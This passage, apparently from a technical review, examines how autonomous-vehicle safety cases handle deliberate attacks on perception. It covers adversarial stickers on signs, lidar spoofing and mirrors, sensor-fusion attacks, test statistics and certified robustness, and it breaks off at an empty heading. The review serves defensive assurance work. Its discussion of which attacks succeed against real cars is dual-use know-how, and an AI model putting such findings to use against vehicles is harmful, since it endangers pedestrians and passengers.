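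For the vehicle, a robustness claim would be about behaviour, for example that a taxi gives way at a junction even if someone has altered the sign. The claim can appear only if the developer's description of the environment includes people who interfere with signs and sensors, as well as roads, weather and traffic. The analysis can then produce requirements about such interference, which the developer can use AMLAS to pass on to the perception model.

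### ISO/PAS 8800 and its inherited boundary

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), usually cited as ISO/PAS 8800, applies to AI in series-production road vehicles. It describes properties of AI systems that a developer can use to argue that no unreasonable risk remains.

Loba and colleagues note that ISO/PAS 8800 shows the safety argument as an activity that spans the system's whole life. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists the recommended sources for the AI system's safety requirements, including the safety requirements that the vehicle design assigns to it, a definition of the inputs it must handle, safety analyses, and weaknesses found in operation. Requirements about deliberate interference could come from any of these. The last source is especially useful because new attacks appear after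 vehicles go on sale. AMLAS, by contrast, concentrates on assurance during development, as *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) observes.

ISO/PAS 8800 is partly open to interpretation on how far it leaves attacks to the cybersecurity standards. It addresses dangerous vehicle behaviour that results from insufficient outputs, systematic errors or random hardware errors in AI elements. A misread stop sign is arguably an insufficient output, even if someone caused the error by putting stickers on the sign. But ISO/PAS 8800 builds on ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) points out that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes developers have already used those standards to break the vehicle's acceptable risk down into error rates and other targets for the AI component. Since ISO 21448 leaves out cybersecurity threats, a developer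 who follows the documents literally may never receive a target that involves an attack.

The evidence for a defence can also be split between two standards. According to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), a pre-processing component that doesn't use AI falls under ISO 26262 even when it is part of an AI system. Suppose a conventional filter discards physically impossible lidar points before they reach the neural network. The network's robustness then depends on a filter that another team assesses under ISO 26262, and that team may have considered only electronic faults.

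### What ISO/IEC TR 5469 adds on malicious inputs

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI in safety functions across industries, deals with attacks much more directly. The Bureau of Indian Standards publishes an identical text as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The clause on "adversarial and intentional malicious inputs" separates inputs that break the software, for example by overflowing its memory, from inputs that make a model compute the wrong answer while the software runs normally. It leaves the first kind to established IT security standards, but warns that best practice for conventional systems is not enough for the second.

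This division suits perception better than the one between safety and cybersecurity, because it depends on what goes wrong, not on anyone's motive. An altered stop sign plainly falls under wrong answers. The clause mentions stickers on physical objects and warns that a model connected directly to its sensors, without an internet connection, can still be attacked.

Developers should evaluate how an attack would affect safety before they decide how much protection to add. The evaluation includes the camera and any processing before the model, since these affect whether the attack works. It also includes who could attack whom. If attackers could harm only themselves, leaving out protection may be appropriate, but this will rarely be the case on a public road. A pedestrian who wears a jacket designed to defeat the detector is the most likely victim, but a passenger or a following motorcyclist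 could also be hurt if the vehicle swerves or brakes late.

According to the clause, developers can defend against attacks by training a model on attack examples, trying to clean the input, altering the input at random or combining several models. Researchers have found cases in which the last three of these defences fail. The clause also states that properties which make a model resist attack can conflict with those that make it safe in ordinary use. Naming a defence in a safety case is therefore not evidence that it works. Because a technical report contains guidance and no requirements, a developer can ignore this guidance and still conform to the road-vehicle standards.

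### SMIRK, a complete public example

Developers rarely publish a safety case for a perception model. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published a complete one, along with the software and data. SMIRK is an emergency braking system for pedestrians that runs only in a simulator. When the radar detects an object less than four seconds from a collision, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network, the anomaly detector, rejects images unlike the training data so that the car doesn't brake for a traffic cone. The conditions are deliberately easy, with a rural road in clear daylight, no other traffic, at most one pedestrian and a top speed of 70 km/h.

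The team followed AMLAS and made four robustness claims.

| Claim about the pedestrian component | Main evidence | What an attacker could exploit |
|---|---|---|
| It performs as required in every situation within the operating conditions | 208,884 verification images; 38 simulated scenarios, repeated with small random changes | The operating conditions contain nobody who interferes |
| It identifies upright pedestrians in any pose | Figures who stand, walk and run at various angles | Poses chosen to defeat the network |
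| It identifies pedestrians of any size | Adults and a child at 10 to 100 metres | Objects that hide or change a person's outline |
| It identifies pedestrians whatever their appearance | Eight simulated figures, three of them in the verification images | Clothing with a printed pattern |

The component met its numerical targets. Within 50 metres, it missed pedestrians in 3.2% of the verification images, below the 7% limit. In the simulated drives, SMIRK braked in all 25 scenarios with a pedestrian and avoided a collision in 23. It never braked for the cones, cubes and other shapes.

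The claim about appearance is much broader than its evidence, which did not include any deliberate attacks. At ranges within 50 metres, the network without the anomaly detector missed pedestrians in only 0.18% of images. The anomaly detector cut false detections but caused most of the misses. Over 90% of the misses it added were of one figure, a male construction worker, probably because his work clothes looked unlike the casual and business clothes in the training data. If ordinary work clothes can cause misses, clothes designed to evade detection could presumably cause more.

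SMIRK also has a rule that once the anomaly detector has rejected an object, the object stays rejected, whatever later images show. An attacker would therefore need to make a pedestrian look strange in only one image, provided the pedestrian was at least 10 metres away, where the detector is active. The rule is reasonable for cones on an empty road, but a reviewer considering attacks would probably have questioned it.

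Borg and colleagues state that they don't discuss security because ISO 21448 excludes hostile attacks. They give security a low priority in the design and name adversarial attacks as a subject for later work. Their safety case is careful and unusually easy to check, but it contains no evidence about deliberate interference. A developer who follows the same documents just as carefully could leave the same gap in the safety case for a real vehicle.

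### From the component to the vehicle

Even if a developer includes attacks in the robustness claim, the claim must still support a conclusion about the vehicle, and it can fail to do so in two ways.

A robustness claim may cover the wrong kind of change. Mathematical methods can prove that a model gives the same answer for an image as long as no pixel changes by more than a small amount. Hawkins and colleagues use the figure 0.06 and remark that such a result shows little about how the model copes with rain. It shows just as little about stickers, because if pixel values run from 0 to 1, a white sticker on a red sign can change some of them by 0.8 or more and leave the rest alone. The proof remains correct, but it covers many faint changes that nobody would make and doesn't cover the sticker, which is an obvious way to interfere with a sign.

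A robustness claim may also concern an error that doesn't matter, since a vehicle rarely acts on one image. Borg and colleagues found that their scoring counted a detection as false when the box around a real pedestrian was badly drawn, even though braking would have been right. SMIRK also braked for the construction worker in all four scenarios in which he appeared, despite missing him in single images.

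This tolerance of errors is weaker against an attacker. AMLAS gives the example of a vehicle that compensates for an unreliable detector by taking the majority result from several consecutive images. If the detector is wrong in 20% of images and the errors are independent, a majority of five is wrong about 6% of the time. But an attacker's printed jacket appears in every image. If it raises the error rate to 80%, the majority is wrong 94% of the time, which is worse than relying on a single image.

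Under these frameworks, the component's requirement must come from the hazard analysis of the whole vehicle. For example, a taxi that travels at 50 km/h, reacts in half a second and brakes at 3 metres per second squared needs about 39 metres to stop. The developer could therefore require the model to recognise a stop sign from 40 metres away, even when stickers of any pattern cover a tenth of its face. The distance comes from the hazard, and the size of the stickers comes from the attacker model. Testers then know what to put on the sign, and a misreading at 80 metres doesn't count as a failure if the model corrects it by 40 metres.

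That answer is right, but the component's safety case can't show that anyone has done the work. AMLAS assumes that the requirement is correct, and the safety case for the whole system has to support that assumption. ISO/PAS 8800 likewise starts from targets that somebody else has set. But *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* argues that such targets don't exist for vehicles that drive themselves but may ask a person to take over.

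SMIRK shows that the right response to a strange image depends on that earlier analysis. The team judged that a driver could easily brake if SMIRK missed a pedestrian, but could do almost nothing about needless emergency braking. It was therefore reasonable for SMIRK not to brake when an image looked strange. A driverless taxi has no driver to brake, so the same component with the same test results would need a different response.

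## Evidence from attack tests

A claim that a vehicle copes with deliberate interference needs evidence from attack tests, in which testers alter what the vehicle senses and record what it does. A successful attack is stronger evidence than a failed one. If a sticker keeps the vehicle from detecting even one stop sign, the claim that it always detects stop signs is false. A sticker that has no effect shows much less, because the perception model may be robust to it or the testers may have printed it badly.

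### From altered images to a vehicle driving itself

The cheapest tests alter recorded data. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) takes camera and lidar recordings from KITTI, a public collection of street drives, and adds the same false object to both before a fusion system processes them. The simulation starts after the attack on each sensor has worked, because modelling the laser and the electromagnetic signal accurately would be computationally complex. This kind of test can show whether the fusion software accepts a perfect false object, but not whether anyone could produce one from the roadside.

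*Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) also uses recorded drives, and tests eight attacks on the camera and three on the radar. The attacks target one sensor at a time, so a developer could not cite the paper as evidence about coordinated attacks.

Altered data are most useful to a safety case when they make the test harder than a real attack. If the software rejects a phantom that matches perfectly in both sensors, it will probably reject the less well-matched one that real equipment would create.

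A simulator also models the rest of the vehicle. When the simulated car brakes, its next camera image changes, so testers can see whether an error grows or dies out. The main weakness is that simulated light and surfaces may not closely match real ones. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes camouflage that hides a vehicle from detectors. On 1:18 scale models, it worked 66% to 73% of the time, depending on the group of detectors. The rates were higher in the simulator, mainly because the simulated scenes did not match the physical ones.

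Tests with printed objects and real signals show whether an attack reaches a real sensor, and tests of a whole vehicle driving itself show how the vehicle then behaves. *MetAdv* (2025) describes a platform for testing attacks first in software alone, then on real hardware, and then on real vehicles, including five commercial ones.

| Test | Claim it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
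| Altered images or recorded sensor data | The perception software accepts or rejects a particular false input | Whether anyone can create that input on a road |
| Simulation of the whole driving system | A particular error does or doesn't lead to a missed stop or hard braking | Whether real sensors in real light make that error |
| Printed objects or false signals aimed at a real sensor on a track | The attack works at the tested distances and in the tested light | Whether the vehicle would act on the error |
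| Production car with a person driving | The car's own software does or doesn't misreport the scene | What a driverless vehicle would do with that report |
| Whole vehicle driving itself | The vehicle does or doesn't do something dangerous in the tested conditions | Other speeds, places and attacks |

Tests on a whole vehicle can still miss a danger if they use the wrong conditions. Zhang and colleagues work out that hiding an object from the lidar leads to a collision only if the fusion software relies mainly on the lidar and the attack continues with little interruption and takes effect at close range. Brief spoofing at long range could therefore look harmless in a test, even if a longer attack at close range would make the same vehicle crash.

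### How few studies tested the whole system

Most early research stopped at the first or third row of the table. In a 2022 review of 53 papers, Shen and colleagues found that only 16 of the 63 attacks and defences (25.4%) had been tested on the whole driving system. For camera object detection, the most studied component, the share was 7.4%. In a comparable review of drone security, every attack paper included a test of the whole drone. Cost is part of the reason, since a suitable driverless vehicle cost about $250,000.

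Shen and colleagues then ran the missing test for three well-known attacks that hide stop signs. They put the altered signs into a simulator with a complete driving system and tried five speeds from 10 to 30 mph, in three kinds of weather and light. Against the detector alone, all three attacks did about as well as their inventors had reported. One hid the sign in more than 90% of images within 10 metres. But two never made the simulated car run the stop sign, and the third did so only at 10 mph. The car had usually detected the sign from further away, and its tracker kept the sign in memory while the detector was failing.

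Shen and colleagues also compared the simulator with the road. Over 20 physical drives, the detection results correlated with the simulated ones at 0.75 on average, which they consider good enough for this kind of attack. This correlation means that detection got better and worse at similar points along the approach, but the rates could still differ, so a developer should be wary of copying a failure rate from a simulator into a safety case.

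Khan and colleagues found in 2026 that most of the studies they reviewed still relied on recorded data or simulation. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) gives this problem as its reason for testing on self-driving hardware.

### Four commercial cars and the same stickers

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* reports the largest test of commercial cars. Ningfei Wang and colleagues, mostly at the University of California, Irvine, presented the paper at the NDSS security conference in 2025. They borrowed or rented four of these five models: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. Under an agreement with the manufacturers, they don't say which four they tested or which result belongs to which car.

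The team reproduced three published attacks that use stickers to hide a sign, and designed each against two publicly available perception models, without any knowledge of the software in the cars. Two of the cars recognise stop signs and three recognise 25 mph speed limit signs (one recognises both), which makes 30 combinations of car, sign and sticker design. The team tested each combination three times, driving at 5 mph on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

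| Car | Sign | Sticker designs that hid the sign | Does the car remember a sign after it disappears? |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Stop | 0 of 6 | No |
| C2 | Stop | 2 of 6 | Yes |
| C2 | Speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| C3 | Speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| C4 | Speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |

The two successful designs worked in all three runs and the other 28 combinations never worked, so the overall success rate was 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6% against models that the attacker had not seen. The reported rates were also a poor guide to which attacks would work. The attack with the highest reported rate, 89.8%, failed against every car, while one with a reported rate of 18.9% hid the stop sign from C2 in every run.

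The two attack methods that worked against C2 had caused no violations in the 2022 simulator. The stickers and software were different, and 5 mph is slower than any simulated speed. Still, a manufacturer that relied on the simulation would have dismissed the two methods that worked on a real product.

These results are for a driver's display, so they don't show that any car would have driven through a junction, but they show that commercial sign recognition can be vulnerable to people who have never seen its code. UC Irvine (2025) announced this as a first, although *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) had already reported consistent success against one commercial car.

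### What changes when a car remembers a sign

To find out why so many attacks failed, the researchers parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, and then removed the sign. They waited 20, 40 or 60 seconds and drove past where it had been. Three of the four cars always behaved as if the sign were still there. Ordinary object tracking usually discards an object within about three seconds of last detecting it, but these cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed its location.

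This makes a sign harder to hide and easier to fake. Suppose the approach to a sign consists of *m* stretches of road, each just long enough for the car to recognise the sign and remember it. If an attack works with probability *x* in each stretch, then:

- a hiding attack has to work in every stretch, with probability *x*^*m*;
- a fake sign has to work in only one, with probability 1 − (1 − *x*)^*m*.

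The number of stretches is the distance at which the car can first recognise the sign, divided by the distance it travels while memorising it. A car that recognises a sign from 30 metres, travels at 12 metres per second and needs half a second to memorise it has five stretches. If the attack works half the time in each stretch, it hides a real sign on 3% of approaches and creates a false sign on 97%.

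Wang and colleagues applied a version of this formula to stickers they printed and measured outdoors, this time with full knowledge of the detector. One attack hid the sign in 47.5% of images on average, but the formula gives it only a 5.2% chance of hiding the sign from a car that remembers signs it has already detected. For a second attack, the corresponding figures were 87.1% and 45.1%. The fake-sign version of the second attack was about a third as effective per image as the hiding version, but the formula gives it an 87.6% chance of success.

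The formula assumes that the stretches are independent, which is doubtful when the same sticker is present in all of them. C2 has sign memory, yet it missed its stop sign in all six runs with the two successful designs. A developer who wants credit for sign memory should therefore measure complete approaches and count both missed real signs and stops for fake ones.

### Hiding a pedestrian from a moving lidar

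The lidar study by Sato and colleagues tested a situation closer to dangerous driving. In its main test, a car with a lidar on its roof approached a pedestrian standing two metres beside the lane on a private road, while a spoofer tried to erase the pedestrian from the lidar data. At 60 km/h, with a recent commercial lidar, the object detector missed the pedestrian in 96% of measurements taken 20 to 30 metres away and in all of those taken 30 to 70 metres away. The braking distance at that speed is about 20 metres, excluding reaction time.

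The team drove four runs at each speed and pooled the measurements. A lidar that scans ten times a second makes about six scans while the car travels ten metres at 60 km/h, so the 96% was probably calculated from about 24 scans across four runs. Scans from the same run share the same aim, weather and pedestrian. The result is strong evidence that the attack can work, but much weaker evidence of how often it would.

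A second test used a lidar with pulse fingerprinting, which helps a lidar tell its own pulses from others. The attack seems to succeed half the time at 20 to 30 metres, but comparing this result with the same study's detection rate under no attack changes how it should be interpreted.

| Distance to pedestrian | Missed without an attack | Missed under attack at 60 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 20–30 m | 51% | 50% |
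| 30–40 m | 47% | 87% |
| 40–50 m | 30% | 100% |
| 50–70 m | 0% | 100% |

The attack made no visible difference at 20 to 30 metres, because the detector was already missing the pedestrian half the time, but it had a large effect further away. Without the middle column, a reader would overestimate the attack's effect at short range and might not notice that the detector was poor to begin with.

Sato and colleagues also attacked a small vehicle that was driving itself with Autoware, an open-source driving system. The vehicle stopped seven metres short of an inflatable car when it was not under attack, but drove into the car when it was. A phantom wall made the same vehicle stop and stay stopped. The crash test was limited to 5 km/h for safety, and the vehicle carried an older lidar without the newer protections. No single test combined a current lidar, a realistic speed and a self-driving vehicle.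 A developer can reasonably infer that the combination would be dangerous, but the safety case has to state that inference.

### Attacks on several sensors at once

Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, used specially shaped objects to deceive a camera and a LiDAR sensor at once. *Navigating Threats* (2024) reports that the attack had a success rate above 90% across several fusion algorithms, and that the team confirmed the effect with 3D-printed objects and real sensors.

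Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2024) also attacked radar in *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving*. In tests with a real vehicle, two small, cheaply made objects of a single type were enough to keep another vehicle continuously hidden from lidar, camera and radar, according to the abstract.

In both of these physical tests, the attack hid a real object. The evidence for the opposite attack, in which camera and lidar report the same phantom, comes from digital tests by Khan and colleagues and in *Cross-Modal Phantom*. A developer should therefore write two separate claims about fusion, because there is physical evidence against assuming that nobody can hide an obstacle from all the sensors, but so far only simulations count against the assumption about matching phantoms.

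### What 300 clean passes can show

Suppose a developer drives a vehicle past altered signs 300 times and it stops every time. If the probability of failure on each pass is *p*, the chance of *n* passes in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate compatible with the result at 95% confidence. For large *n*, this rate is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. This is the rule of thumb applied earlier to 2,000 test runs. So 300 passes without a failure support a claim that the failure rate is at most 1%. A single failure among the 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%.

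A few trials put only a very loose limit on an attack's success rate. In the commercial-car study, 28 combinations had no successful attack in three runs, but each of those results is compatible with an attack that works up to 63% of the time. The two attacks that succeeded in all three runs might work only 37% of the time. Wang and colleagues argue that a few more runs would hardly have changed the results, since no combination gave mixed results and each drive gave the car many chances to see the sign. That is a fair defence of using three runs in a market survey, but a safety case for one of those cars would need more.

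The team needed more than two hours per car for 42 drives, including changing the signs. At that pace, 300 drives would take more than 14 hours, and the light would change during the test. The hypothetical robotaxi in the earlier stop-sign argument had to fail no more than once in 100,000 approaches. Showing that directly would take 300,000 passes without a failure and more than 14,000 hours, so the argument had to be built from several smaller claims.

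The trials also have to be independent. Three hundred images from ten drives are much closer to ten trials than to 300. Driving past one sticker 300 times in the same sunshine provides a lot of evidence about that sticker in sunshine, but almost none about other stickers.

The most serious limit is that the bound covers only the kind of attack that the testers sampled. Suppose testers pick 300 sticker patterns at random from a pool of 10,000, drive past each one once, and see no failures. They can say with 95% confidence that no more than about 1% of the pool would have caused a failure, but that could still be 100 patterns. An attacker who picks a pattern at random has at most about a 1% chance of choosing one of them, but one who can try patterns on a similar vehicle will keep looking until one works and then use it every time. Even if every number in the test report is correct, the failure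 rate for the vehicles this person attacks could be close to 100%.

New attacks also come from outside the pool. Older lidar attacks on a vehicle's estimate of its own position often failed in cities, which have many distinctive features to match. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) changed how the false points move over time and greatly improved the success rate there. A developer who had tested only the older attacks downtown could have recorded hundreds of passes and wrongly concluded that the vehicle could resist this kind of attack there.

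An attack may not use the kind of signal that the testers prepared for. A test campaign limited to lasers, for example, would miss two attacks on lidar. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) uses ordinary mirrors, which emit nothing, to make objects appear in lidar data or vanish from it. *PhantomLiDAR* uses electromagnetic interference, which can disturb a lidar's internal parts even after the lidar has undergone strict testing for electromagnetic compatibility.

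### Testers who know the defence

In an adaptive test, the testers have the same advantage as an attacker. They know how the vehicle's defence works, and they change their attack until it succeeds or they run out of time.

The result of an attack test can depend heavily on the testers' knowledge and effort. Against two lidars with pulse fingerprinting, the best earlier removal attack erased at most 20% of the points in the targeted area. A developer who tested with that attack could have concluded that fingerprinting solved the problem. Sato and colleagues redesigned the attack using what they knew of how each lidar scans. Against the same lidars, their version erased 96% of the points on one and all of them on the other.

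When Shen and colleagues looked for tests that used adaptive attacks, they found some form of them in only three of the eight papers that proposed defences. The defence held up in all three, but its inventors had run the tests. Results from outside testers, or at least from testers with no financial stake in the defence, would be more convincing.

An adaptive test needs a stated budget, because a failed attack means little unless readers know how hard the testers tried. For example, four testers might get the fusion software, a spare vehicle, £40,000 for equipment and six weeks. If they fail to cause hard braking, the developer can claim that the vehicle withstood that much effort by people with that much knowledge. The developer can then use this claim in the attacker model, where readers can judge whether a real attacker might have more time.

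The test also needs a stopping rule, fixed before it starts. Otherwise the developer can stop when the results look good or start again after failures. A vehicle that fails on 1% of passes has about a 5% chance of completing 300 passes without a failure. If the developer runs ten such batches, with trivial software changes in between, the chance that at least one batch has no failures rises to about 40%, so a report that mentions only that batch would be worthless.

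It helps to search for attacks first and measure the worst one afterwards. During the search, the testers try whatever they like. They then take the most harmful attack they found, stop changing it, and repeat it on fresh runs often enough to estimate its success rate. The 3/*n* bound then applies to the worst known attack rather than to an average over many weak ones. It still doesn't cover attacks that a better team would have found with more time.

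### What a test report must contain

Companies use different criteria for security tests, which makes their results hard to compare, according to practitioners in *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025). Curran and colleagues make the same complaint about researchers, some of whom count any misclassification as a success. Before a safety case relies on an attack test, the report should contain at least the following:

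- The claim that the test supports, and a definition of failure in terms of what the vehicle does, such as braking above a stated force. The testers should write both down before the first run.
- The exact vehicle, sensor models and software version, and whether the map and every sensor were in use. Results from an anonymous car cannot support a claim about a particular one.
- The testers' knowledge, equipment, time and money, and any interest they have in the outcome.
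- The attacks they tried, how they chose them, and the known attacks they left out, including any that use a different kind of signal or written instructions on signs.
- Proof that the attack itself worked. Wang and colleagues first checked their reproduced stickers against the detectors in the original papers, so a later failure against a car was unlikely to be the fault of a bad sticker.
- Results without an attack, from the same places, speeds and light.
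- The speeds, distances, weather and light tested, next to those in the operational design domain, so that a reader can see the gaps.
- Numbers of independent runs and failures, with confidence limits. Percentages of images are not enough.
- Every run, including abandoned ones, with the stopping rule and any software changes made along the way.
- For simulated or track tests, the evidence that the results carry over to the road.
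- Recordings that an assessor can replay, and a list of the changes to the vehicle that would make the results invalid.

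## Evidence from mathematical bounds, redundant sensors and monitoring

A mathematical proof can cover every change to an image up to a stated limit, including changes nobody has thought of, whereas an attack test covers only the attacks the testers tried. Extra sensors and monitoring software can also reduce the harm from an unforeseen attack, but the developer has to show that the same attack doesn't defeat them.

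### Proofs about small changes

Certified robustness is a proof that a model's answer stays the same for every change within a stated limit. One method, randomized smoothing, works with almost any image classifier. The software makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that no change smaller than a radius *R* can alter that answer, where

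*R* = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*_B)).

σ is the standard deviation of the noise, *p*_A is the probability of the most common answer and *p*_B is the probability of the second most common. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all of them.

Suppose σ is 0.5, and the model labels 90% of the noisy copies "stop sign" and 10% "speed limit sign". Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28, so *R* = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64. In practice the developer estimates both probabilities from a sample and uses cautious limits for them. The guarantee therefore holds with high confidence rather than certainty.

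A radius of 0.64 covers an attack that changes 1,000 pixel values by about 0.02 each. A sticker that changes 900 values by 0.8 has a size of 24, nearly 40 times the radius. Covering the sticker with the same probabilities would require a σ of about 19, and noise that strong would hide the sign completely.

More noise also reduces accuracy. On ImageNet, a benchmark of everyday photographs, Cohen and colleagues certified the correct answer for 49% of images at a radius of 0.5 but only 12% at 3.0, and ordinary accuracy fell from 67% to 44%. Newer methods do better. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports 76.1% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images, against 29.2% for the best earlier method in its comparison. However, that result covers pixel changes that add up to no more than 3.0, and the sticker's changes add up to 720.

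### Certificates against stickers

A patch certificate suits stickers better because it holds for any change within a limited area. *PatchCleanser* (2021) introduced a method that covers parts of the image with masks, chosen so that at least one hides the whole patch wherever it is. The developer checks that the classifier gives the right answer on the clean image under every pair of masks. If it does, no single patch of the assumed size can change the final answer. Once one mask hides the patch, the classifier gives the right answer whatever second mask the software adds. A wrong answer can't stay the same under every second mask, because one of them will hide the patch and the classifier will then give the right answer.

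*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) reports that the method has an ordinary accuracy of 83.9% on ImageNet and a certified accuracy of 62.1% against a square patch covering 2% of the image. The defender has to supply an upper estimate of the patch's size, because the masks must be large enough to cover it (*PatchDEMUX*, 2025). If a stop sign 75 centimetres wide fills the image, 2% corresponds to a square sticker about 11 centimetres wide. The certificate doesn't cover a larger sticker or a second one. In a comparison in *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026), two leading methods could not certify any image against two patches of 48 by 48 pixels, each covering less than 5% of the image.

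Earlier masking certificates also start from a clean image, but someone may already have altered the images a vehicle receives on the road. Zhou and colleagues try up to four masks at once, which lets them certify some answers for images that already contain a patch. They recovered and certified the right answer for 35.1% of the ImageNet photographs that the unprotected model misclassified because of a 16-pixel-wide patch. Certifying ImageNet's 50,000 validation images took 34 hours on one graphics card, or about 2.4 seconds each. A car at 50 km/h travels 34 metres in that time, so a vehicle would need much faster processing to use such certificates while driving.

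### The best results on driving tasks

Object detection is harder to certify than classification because the model has to locate the object as well as classify it. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) splits the image along many lines, masks one side at a time and runs the detector on the other. In tests on everyday photographs with a patch covering 1% of the image, the method certified 68.0% of objects when the patch was far from the object, but only 22.5% when the patch could lie on it, as a pattern printed on a jacket would. The certificate guarantees only that the reported box overlaps some part of the object.

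The most relevant driving results are in *COMMIT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024), which certified systems that combine camera and lidar in the CARLA driving simulator. For one set of tests, it proved that the system would detect the car ahead in every case, however far an attacker turned that car within a set range, which was about 25 percentage points better than with a single sensor. It also guaranteed a minimum overlap between the reported box and the car in 53.23% of cases. These certificates cover only turning the car and moving it nearer or further away, not stickers or laser pulses.

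*Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (2026) tests smoothing on the prediction stage too. Still, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) judge in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that methods with guarantees have not scaled to something as complex as a self-driving car's object detector.

A certificate holds only for the set of changes it was computed for, because the proof finds the worst case within that set. Turning a sign slightly, for instance, alters thousands of pixels, so a certificate with a small limit on pixel changes is unlikely to cover it. Xiang and colleagues conclude that nobody can certify a model against an attacker of unknown ability.

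A certificate also does not show that the answer is right. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that an altered image can receive a certificate for the wrong answer. A model that called everything a stop sign would receive a certificate for every image. They also warn that attackers who can see the certificates can use them to guide their search for an attack.

When a developer certifies a set of sign images against one 11-centimetre sticker, the proof covers every pattern the sticker could have, which tests cannot do. The claim should state the limit, and the attacker model should justify assuming one sticker of that size.

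### The arithmetic of two sensors

Suppose, using invented figures, that an attack deceives a vehicle's lidar with probability 0.01 and its camera with probability 0.01. If the two events are independent, the attack deceives both with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Otherwise, the second factor must be the probability that the attack deceives the camera given that it has deceived the lidar.

| Situation | Chance that the camera fails once the lidar has failed | Chance that both fail |
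|---|---|---|
| The failures are independent | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| One lidar failure in ten has a cause that always defeats the camera too | About 0.11 | About 0.0011 |
| The attacker uses an object designed to deceive both | 0.9 | 0.009 |

If the sensors fail independently, adding the camera makes a complete deception 100 times less likely than with lidar alone. With the shared cause, it is about nine times less likely, and against an attacker who targets both sensors, the camera provides almost no improvement. Such an attack, shown in the last row, is plausible. In simulations reported in *Novel Vulnerability Discoveries, Measurements, and Attack Designs for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Wang, 2024), a car crashed into a specially shaped traffic cone in all 100 runs.

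Independent failure is a poor assumption even without an attacker. The TIGARS notes by Bloomfield and colleagues review experiments in which different people wrote programs for the same task. Using two programs together typically cut the failure rate by a factor of 10 to 100, less than expected if they failed independently, because people make similar mistakes on the hard parts of a problem. Bloomfield and Rushby call simply multiplying failure rates "simplistic". They see no feasible way to prove independence, though a developer can gather modest evidence for it and look for signs of dependence.

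The benefit also depends on how the vehicle combines the sensors. If it brakes when either sensor reports an obstacle, an attacker must deceive both to hide a real obstacle but only one to create a phantom. If each sensor independently has a 0.01 chance of reporting a phantom, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99², or about 0.02. The second sensor therefore makes real obstacles much harder to hide but roughly doubles the chance of needless braking. A majority vote can't resolve a disagreement between two sensors. The TIGARS cart handled disagreements by giving its lidar more weight and using the camera as a check, which lost some of the benefit of having both.

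### Evidence that the sensors fail differently

The developer needs to measure how often the sensors fail together, in addition to listing sensors from different suppliers. Testers could deceive the lidar repeatedly and count how often the camera also fails. If the lidar attack worked in 300 independent runs and the camera was right in all of them, the 3/*n* rule would support a camera failure rate of at most 1% when that attack deceives the lidar. Testers would then have to try attacks designed for both sensors, which the first test doesn't cover.

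Other sources of information may be harder for an attacker at the roadside to change:

- A stored map still contains a stop sign that someone has covered. But the vehicle has to know where it is to use the map, so false satellite signals could defeat this check.
- Memory of earlier frames helps when an object suddenly vanishes. Bloomfield and Rushby describe software that predicts what the sensors should report next and treats a large error as a surprise to investigate. If a car ahead disappears, the software can assume that something is blocking the view and slow down. This doesn't help with an object that the attacker has hidden from the start.
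- Physical consistency is another check. A real car blocks the view behind it, returns a radar echo and doesn't appear ten metres ahead from nowhere. A phantom that moves plausibly passes the last of these checks, so the developer needs to test each check separately.

How the software uses these sources matters as much as how many there are. In 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Arizona although its radar had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and the tracker never determined her path. The crash did not involve an attack, but Bloomfield and Rushby's account of it shows that a system can waste correct detections by combining its sensors badly.

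Retraining can also make evidence of diversity out of date. Bloomfield and colleagues retrained a neural network that classified computer-network traffic, and its accuracy rose from 97.7% to 99%. However, of the 170,603 test items, it misclassified 784 that it had previously classified correctly. If a camera model changed in the same way, it could stop recognising the very objects that the lidar misses. The developer should therefore repeat the joint tests after retraining, even if average accuracy has improved.

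### Monitors, false alarms and missed attacks

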